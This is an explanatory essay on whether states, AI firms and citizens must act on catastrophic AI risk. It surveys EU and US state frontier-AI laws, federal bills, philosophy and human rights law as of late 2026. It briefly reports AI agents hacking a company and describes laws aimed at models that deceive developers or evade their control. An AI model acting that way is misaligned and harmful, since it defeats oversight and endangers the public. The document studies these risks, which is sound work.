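# Who Must Act on AI Risk When Governments Have Not: The Duties of States, Firms and Citizens

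## The argument and the state of AI law

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several of the largest AI firms, believe that advanced AI could kill as many people as a war or a pandemic, or end the human species. Many of them also think governments are responsible for preventing this. Where governments have not acted, AI firms, their employees, ordinary citizens and protesters have to work out whether the duty is now theirs and what they may do about it. Whether bystanders take on a duty that someone else has failed to meet is an old question. In the case of AI, the answer depends partly on moral theory and partly on existing law, which requires more than people often suppose.

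The dispute was unusually open in the United States in September 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for slower development, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a researcher had earlier resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and that AI agents from OpenAI had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also wanted more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

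The federal government declined to act. On September 14 President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these posts along with the reply from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that the firms could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

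Johnson had already said on television that Congress could not rush a law. CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* reported that Democrats, led by Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the House to stay in session until it had done something decisive. Johnson answered, as Shutt reported in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*, that Congress was "right there where we need to be" because a bipartisan task force had written a 273-page report in December 2024. But he also said Congress could not yet turn the report into a bill, because nobody in the room knew what the bill should look like and the people with the latest information were inside the AI labs. The House left on September 16 for a seven-week election break. The Senate was little different. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told reporters, "We never do anything until we have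 a holy heck moment."

### The argument

Someone who watches all this and concludes "then it is up to us" is relying on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It goes like this:

1. AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Preventing that catastrophe is first of all the state's duty.
3. The state has not done so.
4. When the party with the first duty fails to act, the duty passes to others who can act at reasonable cost.
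5. So firms, citizens and activists have duties to act on AI risk.

The replies from Washington object to different parts of the argument. The "hoax" claim denies premise 1. Trump's remark about existing criminal and regulatory power denies premise 3, since a state that already has the tools it needs has arguably not left anything undone. Johnson's claim that the firms can police themselves reorders premise 2 by putting the firms first. His complaint about missing information grants that there is no federal law but denies that this is a failure, much as a doctor who waits for a scan has not neglected the patient. His point about China raises a trade-off, because a state can have a duty to reduce one danger and still have reason to hold back if the remedy creates another.

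Most of the disagreement about who must act concerns questions that the argument's wording leaves open. "Has not done so" covers both a legislature that never took up the subject and one that considered proposals and rejected them. The difference matters in a democracy, because a rejection may be the public's own choice. "Serious" is not given a number, though a one-in-four chance of disaster would justify very different conduct from a one-in-a-million chance. "Can act" implies that there is something useful to do, but a firm that pauses while its rivals continue may suffer heavy losses without reducing the risk.

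For AI firms, the conclusion also follows without premises 2 to 4. The owner of a dangerous dog must keep it under control whether or not the town has a leash law. Similarly, a firm that is itself creating the danger has a duty to take care from the start, without another party having to pass it on. This reasoning does not cover citizens and employees who don't help build dangerous systems, so the case for their duties depends much more on the idea that duties pass from one party to another.

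### Responsibility, duty and the right to decide

"Responsible" has two senses that are easy to confuse in this debate. Backward-looking responsibility is blame or credit for what has happened, while forward-looking responsibility is the task of bringing something about or preventing it. When a washing machine floods a flat, the tenant who overloaded it may be to blame, but the plumber has the task of stopping the water. The numbered argument is about forward-looking responsibility. A citizen can have a duty to press for AI law without being to blame for its absence, and proving that Congress is at fault for a gap in the law does not settle who should fill it.

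Responsibility for a task can pass from one party to others. The party first in line has the primary duty to act, and the others acquire a default duty if that party does not. At a swimming pool, the lifeguard has the primary duty to rescue a swimmer in trouble. If the lifeguard is asleep, the people at the poolside acquire a default duty to rescue the swimmer.

The conclusion that firms and citizens must act on AI risk can mean two things. It can mean that they must make the state act, by voting, lobbying, giving evidence or marching. Or it can mean that they must do the state's job themselves, by setting limits on the technology, holding developers to those limits and stopping the projects that look too dangerous. Bystanders who see someone drowning while the lifeguard sleeps face a similar choice between waking the lifeguard and jumping in. People often confuse the two, and an argument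 that justifies waking the lifeguard can fall well short of justifying jumping in. Pressing the state to act leaves the decision with the state and usually requires little of them. Doing its job means deciding on behalf of other people, and it also takes competence, since a poor swimmer who jumps in may drown along with the person in trouble. Some conduct is hard to classify. Protesters who block the entrance of an AI firm may hope to persuade legislators or to stop the work directly, and the justification they need depends on which they intend.

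A default duty also does not have to fall on private people first. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The bill's sponsor in the state senate said that Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports both remarks, which together amount to premise 4 with a state government as the substitute. Anyone who argues that the duty has reached firms or citizens therefore has to explain why it did not stop with another public body.

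Doing the state's job raises a question of legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is a good one. A flatmate who spends the shared savings on a sofa without asking had no right to do so, even if the sofa is a good choice. Similarly, an AI firm's engineers may know far better than any legislator how fast AI development can safely go, but that knowledge does not by itself give them authority over everyone who would live with the result. A protester who thinks the engineers are wrong does not gain that authority just by being right, either.

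Proportionality requires that the harm an act does not be excessive compared with the harm one can expect it to prevent. Smashing a car window is proportionate if it frees a child on a hot day, but not if it only saves some frozen food. The harm one can expect to prevent depends on the act's chance of success as well as the size of the disaster. If the child is in a different car, smashing the window prevents no harm, however terrible the danger.

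### What the law requires in December 2026

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it is false of AI in general. Whether it holds depends on the risk and the place.

The European Union has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted or withdrawn.

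The delays to the AI Act that made news affect its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, rather than its rules on catastrophic risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, explains that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Europeans can fairly complain that protection against unfair or unsafe everyday AI has been delayed, but not that the law ignores catastrophic risk.

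In the United States, the binding law on catastrophic AI risk is state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI statute, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explained that the three share one template. The statutes cover firms that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

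New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, calls a risk catastrophic if there is a real and foreseeable chance that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York law thus defines the danger that the president called a hoax. Illinois will require developers to report a model that deceives them, outside a controlled test,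 to escape oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

The three laws differ in their dates and deadlines:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Some duties from January 1, 2027, most from January 1, 2028 |
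| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

The reporting deadlines for California and New York come from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The early Illinois duties are modest. Developers must file a statement of who owns and runs them, and must not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk. Illinois will not require the frameworks, incident reports or a yearly independent audit until 2028. No other state requires such an audit. Of the three statutes, only California's main duties are in force today. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so the template would have something like national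 reach once all of it applies.

The law requires a developer to plan, disclose, report and, in Illinois, submit to audit. The developer does not need permission to train or release a model, and no level of risk obliges it to stop. New York fines a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a firm that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, and they are negligible for the largest firms. New York's public records law also exempts the incident reports, so citizens who might want to press the state to act cannot get them on request.

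A more awkward problem, which emerged after the laws passed, is that their definition of a frontier model may exclude most of a leading developer's new models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the firm released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported. The three states use the same number to define a frontier model, though Kaplan was making a technical point about how to measure progress and may not have counted operations as the statutes do. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer, and owe the state a framework, if any one of its models had exceeded the threshold. But duties that attach to a particular model, such as the report at release, might not apply to the models below it. Europe's threshold is ten times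 lower and should catch more models.

### The federal government and other countries

Congress has passed no law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, and the White House has relied on orders that do not require developers to take part. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets AI firms give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime. A second order, of September 29, tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and puts no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord on model controls and audits that six technology companies signed with Trump the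 same day is voluntary. In October Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported.

The administration has also worked against the laws that do exist. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that keep them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination, which does not concern catastrophic risk (Pillsbury, 2026). By June the wider effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Ron DeSantis,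 the Republican governor of Florida, had said from the start that an executive order cannot block states from legislating. Congress does have that power, and some members have proposed using it.

The most important bill here is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It grew out of a 269-page draft whose other parts went into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of those bills cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act would turn much of the state template into federal law and would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". In exchange, the bill as introduced would override state laws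 on AI development for three years, including the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois. Its supporters see it as replacing a patchwork of state laws with a national minimum standard. Some AI safety advocates and Democrats object to the override. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

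The other main proposals, as WLRN and Roll Call described them in September, range from technical guidance to an outright ban:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Oblige developers of powerful systems to keep a means of shutting them down; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | In the House since July 23 |
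| Testing programme | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | In the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Have the federal standards institute write guidance on finding and controlling AI agents | Sponsors had announced it |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanently forbid AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, or that could dominate humans | Sponsors had announced it |
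| Revised Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Reportedly make firms legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms | Sponsors had not released the text |

None has become law. On December 4 there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

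Britain has so far relied on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the makers of the most powerful models, but no such statute appears to have followed. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a service to the public. These rules are closer to prior approval than anything in the American statutes, but they deal mainly with content and public order. Chinese official guidance discusses loss of control over AI but does not make preventing it a specific legal duty.

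Given these laws, people who complain that nobody regulates AI need to specify what is missing. A developer that hides a catastrophic risk, or has no plan for one, can already be breaking the law in Europe and California. But if a developer trains a model its own staff consider too dangerous, and says so in its published framework, it breaks no American law aimed at that danger, and no American official has a power designed to stop it. Neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws forbids, as such, an attempt to build a system more capable than its makers can control. The argument from default duties is strongest when premise 3 refers to these two gaps.

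## The view that governments already have a duty to act

Premise 2 of the argument is that preventing an AI catastrophe is first of all the state's duty. It is often left undefended because hardly anyone disputes that governments should protect people's lives. But it needs a defence, because its proponents claim that states owe people protection from this danger now, before any disaster and while experts still disagree about whether one is coming. They support the claim with political philosophy, the cost-benefit analysis that officials use for safety measures such as crash barriers, and human rights law.

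### Protection and the authority of the state

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of a government's duty to protect its people in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a common power over them live in constant fear of violent death. They escape by giving up their right to govern themselves to a sovereign who can keep them safe. Their duty to obey lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect them. On this account, a government that lets private firms endanger everyone's life neglects the job that justifies its authority.

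Hobbes explains why the state has the task of protecting people, but he gives citizens almost no way to hold the state to it. He made the sovereign the judge of which dangers are real, and he gave subjects no standing to complain that the sovereign had judged badly. A president who calls AI takeover a hoax may be failing in his duty, but for Hobbes he answers for that only to God. In Hobbes's view, subjects must also keep obeying a sovereign who can still protect them but chooses not to.

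Henry Shue, an American political philosopher, started instead from the people who need protection. In *Basic Rights* (1980) he argued that physical security is a basic right, because people cannot enjoy any other right while someone can credibly threaten to kill them. In his account, having a right means being able to demand that society guarantee it against "standard threats". Everyone must avoid depriving others of their security, but a guarantee also requires someone to protect people from those who would, and to help the victims when protection fails. Shue's duty to protect includes designing institutions so that people don't have strong incentives to harm others. By that standard, if each AI firm cuts its safety work for fear of losing the market to a less careful rival, a state that leaves those incentives in place is failing in its duty, even if every firm means well.

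Shue asked society to guarantee security only against "standard" threats, and AI may not count as one, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. His later essay on climate change, "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010), is closer to the case of AI. There he argued that people must prevent a massive loss, even without a precise probability, if they understand how it would come about, if the conditions for it are building up, and if prevention does not cost too much. The possible loss from AI is plainly large enough. It is more doubtful that anyone understands the mechanism well enough. Researchers can describe how a system might escape control and can test for parts of that behaviour, but physicists understood the greenhouse effect much better than that when Shue was writing.

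In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that vulnerability explains our special duties better than promises or family ties do. These include the duties that parents owe their own children and doctors owe their patients. On his view, if your choices can seriously affect my interests, you have a special responsibility to protect them, and the more your choices affect me, the stronger that responsibility is. People are very exposed to what governments choose to do about AI, because refusing to use a chatbot would not protect them from a pandemic that a chatbot helped someone else create.

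Goodin's principle also gives governments duties to people abroad. A woman in Nairobi may be as exposed to the US government's decisions about AI as a woman in Ohio, but she cannot vote in US elections. Under Hobbes's bargain, in which people obey a state in return for protection, the US government owes her nothing.

Citizens are vulnerable to the choices of AI firms as well as those of the state, so vulnerability alone does not give the state primary responsibility. The state has primary responsibility because it can bind every developer in its territory at once, which no firm can do to its rivals. For the same reason, its responsibility shrinks if a national rule would only move the dangerous work abroad.

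### What a small cut in risk is worth

Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The figure measures what people would pay for a little more safety, not what they would pay to avoid certain death. Officials estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

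The population of the United States is about 330 million. If a policy lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, it saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, that is worth:

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley give a more careful version. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. They also discount the benefit, because American agencies count a benefit ten years away for less than the same benefit today. They do the calculation twice, once cautiously, with the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and once with figures they find more reasonable.

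| | Simple sum | Cautious case | More reasonable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of Americans who would die | All | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Lives saved on average | 330,000 | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount, over ten years | None | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $3.3 trillion | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

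They compare these benefits with the cost of a ten-year programme, which would be less than $400 billion, and find that the benefits are greater even in the cautious case. Most of the money would go on pandemic measures, such as prototype vaccines and monitoring waste water for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go on AI safety and governance. On the cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

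The argument's weak point is how much the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley do not measure this reduction. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, or 0.1 percentage points. If the true figure were below about 0.06 percentage points, the programme would fail their cautious test. How likely a catastrophe is without the programme is a separate dispute.

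Their AI spending also funds research, which burdens only taxpayers. A law that slowed AI down would burden others too, by delaying medicines and economic growth, and Shulman and Thornley themselves list lost technologies among the burdens of very cautious regulation. On the cautious figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 points would justify a slowdown costing up to $646 billion, about 2% of annual American economic output. Testing and monitoring AI are therefore easy to justify, but justifying a long halt would require showing that it cuts the risk by much more.

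Many people who worry about extinction count the future generations who would never be born, which makes the stakes far larger. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave those generations out because many citizens don't accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. That premise would also require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy could keep such a policy going. About 80% of the years of life that the programme would save for Americans belong to people already living. Those years are worth $517 billion in the cautious case, which still exceeds the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley add that a policy based only on the interests of present citizens would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one built around future generations.

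However, passing a cost-benefit test does not by itself make a policy a duty. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to show that the benefits of a major regulation exceed its costs, but they do not oblige agencies to adopt every regulation that passes. Governments should still apply the test consistently. A government that spends money on safer roads because it values each life saved at $11.8 million owes its citizens an explanation if it passes up a cheaper way to save their lives. A favorable result also counters one excuse that Shue and Goodin would have to allow, that protection costs too much.

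### The right to life in international law

Human rights law comes closest to making the duty legally binding on states. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of independent experts that monitors the treaty, gives its fullest account of Article 6 in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. In the committee's reading, states must pass laws or take other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private firms, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. However, states need only take reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on them. A state must also ensure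 that companies based in its territory do not endanger people abroad in a direct and foreseeable way. The Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) says that the committee arguably expands the usual rule on whom a state must protect abroad. The United States disputes the committee's view on this point, and general comments are not themselves binding.

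The European Court of Human Rights has set a stricter test for how close a danger must be before a state has to act. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), it held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The case concerned a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 wounded him and shot his father dead. The police had known for months that something was wrong, but the court found no breach. If the same test applied to AI, a state could wait to act until the danger was close.

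Climate change has made the state's duty to act less dependent on an immediate danger. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The judges held that a state's primary duty is to adopt rules that can mitigate climate change and to apply them effectively in practice. They gave states little discretion over whether to set adequate goals but much more over how to reach them. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, the court found "critical gaps" in Swiss law, which set no national limit on emissions, and held that the authorities had not acted in time. Bähr (2025), the association's lawyer, reads the judgment as requiring immediate action and interim goals on the way to net zero.

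The case is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. The women won under the right to respect for private and family life, while their claims under the right to life did not succeed, according to ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*. The judges could also measure Switzerland against climate treaties and its own missed targets, whereas AI has no agreed quantity like tonnes of carbon dioxide and no treaty that sets a limit. Reich, in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, treats the judgment as a demand for proper procedure. That reading is easier to apply to AI, because a court doesn't need to know exactly how large a danger is to ask whether a government has studied it, set a goal and kept to a timetable.

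In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on states' duties to one another over climate change. The opinion does not bind states but carries substantial persuasive authority, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications from the ICJ’s Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses* (2025). The judges held that a state must use due diligence, meaning all the means at its disposal, to prevent significant harm to the environment. The care required depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a grave enough harm requires care even if its probability is modest. States must also regulate private operators and enforce the rules. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) explains that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

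The opinion is about the environment, and a rogue AI system or an AI-assisted cyberattack is not obviously an environmental harm. But the International Court of Justice traced the duty partly to its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which was about naval mines. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The judges said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. That principle could apply just as easily to a data centre, although the state would have to know a good deal about what was happening inside.

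### From scientific doubt to a duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Michigan Journal of International Law, 2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this body of law to AI. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody has established how large that risk is.

The argument begins with the scientific disagreement about AI. Scientists agree that some activities are dangerous and that others may be, even when they don't know how likely the harm is. With AI, they disagree about whether the threat exists at all. International law has a rule for acting under this kind of doubt, the precautionary principle. Proof can come too late to be of use, as Vanuatu's ambassador warned in the climate negotiations of 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Under the best-known version of the principle, in the Rio Declaration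 of 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

Druzin and colleagues then extend the precautionary principle beyond the environment. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, World Trade Organization food-safety rules and European rulings on medicines, and conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law. This is the weakest step in their argument. They note in their own footnotes that a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and that some scholars confine it to the environment.

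Druzin and colleagues then have to show that precaution obliges states to act, since on a weaker reading it only permits them to. The weaker reading would still help a government defend restrictions on AI products against a complaint under trade law, for example. For the stronger reading, they rely on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice adopted that passage in its climate opinion, so this step is better supported than the last. Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a treaty in a 2010 dispute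 over pulp mills.

Finally, they tie precaution to the right to life, because human rights law already has courts and committees that hear complaints. In answer to the *Osman* test, they point out that judges have not required an immediate threat to a named person when an activity endangers the public at large. Their best example is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). Experts warned the authorities in 1991 that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. Nobody acted, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life.

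Druzin and colleagues give a weaker example when they cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, Torres Strait islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the sea might make their islands unlivable in ten to fifteen years. The committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islanders. A government that expects dangerous AI only in the 2040s could likewise argue that it still has time to protect its people.

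If the argument works, states must have laws and agencies that cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous AI work, as the Strasbourg judges require for other dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of those rules open. They also wrote that existing laws did not address the threat of extinction. That criticism was fairer before Europe's duties on models with systemic risk took effect and the three American states passed their statutes.

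Their critics say that precaution would give up assured benefits to guard against a speculative danger. The law professor John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the standard attack on the precautionary principle. Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases he favours a large margin of safety at the lowest cost. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Sunstein, but governments must still decide how large that margin should be.

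The article makes a strong case that a state must not ignore the danger, but a weaker case that international law already requires a licence for every frontier model.

### American law, discretion and enforcement

An American court would probably reject a claim that the government has a constitutional duty to protect citizens from AI. The leading case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County officials in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua severely, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the guarantee of due process limits what the state may do to people but does not require it to protect them from one another. Courts make an exception for people in the state's custody, and some lower courts make another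 for dangers that officials created. Neither exception obviously applies to a government that lets a private company train an AI model.

But the case settles only what a victim can demand in court under the Constitution. The majority said that the people of Wisconsin could create such a duty by ordinary legislation, and Congress could do the same for AI. A country also cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to its own domestic law. However, the Senate approved the Covenant with a declaration that its rights do not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so Americans cannot yet rely on the treaty's right to life in those courts.

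Discretion is a more general problem because courts let governments choose how to meet a duty, and a government can present almost any policy as such a choice. The US government could say that it has chosen voluntary testing and existing criminal law over a new statute. *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggests how a court might answer. Switzerland also had policies, and the judges asked whether they added up to an adequate framework. Even if the president calls a power "tremendous", it would not satisfy a duty to apply the rules in practice if officials never used it against the danger.

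Enforcement is weakest in the United States, where most frontier AI is made. The country has not agreed to let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. It does accept complaints from other states, but governments have been unwilling to use that procedure, and the committee can only issue findings. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is more open to legal challenge because the European Convention on Human Rights binds its government and the AI law Labour promised in 2024 has yet to appear. An association like the Swiss one could bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights, though it would have to persuade the judges that a disputed threat is foreseeable enough.

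Defenders of the duty don't think any of this refutes it. A debtor still owes the money even if the creditor cannot find a court. Law without a sanction can also work indirectly, when legislators cite it or a national court uses it to interpret a statute. The UN General Assembly asked for the climate opinion after Vanuatu led a campaign for it, and it could ask for one on AI. But a ruling takes years, and compensation would be of little use after the worst outcomes.

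### The minimum duty, and when delay breaches it

Without first settling how dangerous AI is, governments can investigate the risk, monitor AI firms, prepare for a disaster and legislate. The legal sources support all four actions.

The duty to investigate comes first because the other duties depend on it. The International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and it excused only those that lack the capacity. Speaker Johnson has complained that the people with the latest information are inside the AI labs. If he is right, the government has a duty to get that information from the labs. The June 2026 order on early access is a start, but it covers only firms that choose to take part.

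Monitoring has to continue after the first inquiry. The UN Human Rights Committee requires "continuous supervision" of private bodies that can endanger life, such as transport companies and hospitals. AI changes faster than either, so a report from December 2024 is of little use for judging the models of December 2026.

Preparation is the easiest duty to defend, since it places almost no burden on AI firms and is useful even if the danger comes from elsewhere. The committee asks states to develop contingency plans where necessary, including for radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. Verfassungsblog also lists notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence, which for AI would mean warning other governments about a system that had got out of control.

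Governments have the most discretion over legislation. They must have binding rules and some means of enforcing them, but no court has said that the rules must include a licence, a cap on computing power or a power to halt training. Laws passed by US states also count, because the United States answers for the whole country in international law. It can therefore cite the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as part of how it meets its duty. Its position would be weaker if Congress overrode those statutes without replacing them with something comparable.

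The International Court of Justice refers to "undue delay", but no source gives a date on which waiting becomes a breach. The cases suggest that a delay is undue when officials know about a threat, or would if they had looked, and have no good reason for failing to take an available measure that would reduce it without a disproportionate burden. Turkey met this description after the warning about the rubbish tip, but Australia did not because it still had time and had begun to build defences.

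By that standard, the American government's inaction is easier to excuse for some duties than for others. The heads of the main AI firms have warned it in public, so it cannot plausibly say that nobody did. A refusal to require even the information it says it lacks is therefore hard to excuse, because that information is easy to obtain and every later decision depends on it. The delay in choosing between a kill-switch law and a licensing law is easier to defend while Congress is really working on the choice. That defense weakens with each session that ends without a vote, unless waiting makes the eventual law better.

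## The view that governments may wait

A government that has passed no law on a danger has not necessarily neglected it. Some economists, computer scientists and politicians think waiting to legislate on catastrophic AI risk is permissible or even right. Some of their reasons would also excuse firms and citizens from acting, while others would leave them with more to do.

### Four claims about waiting

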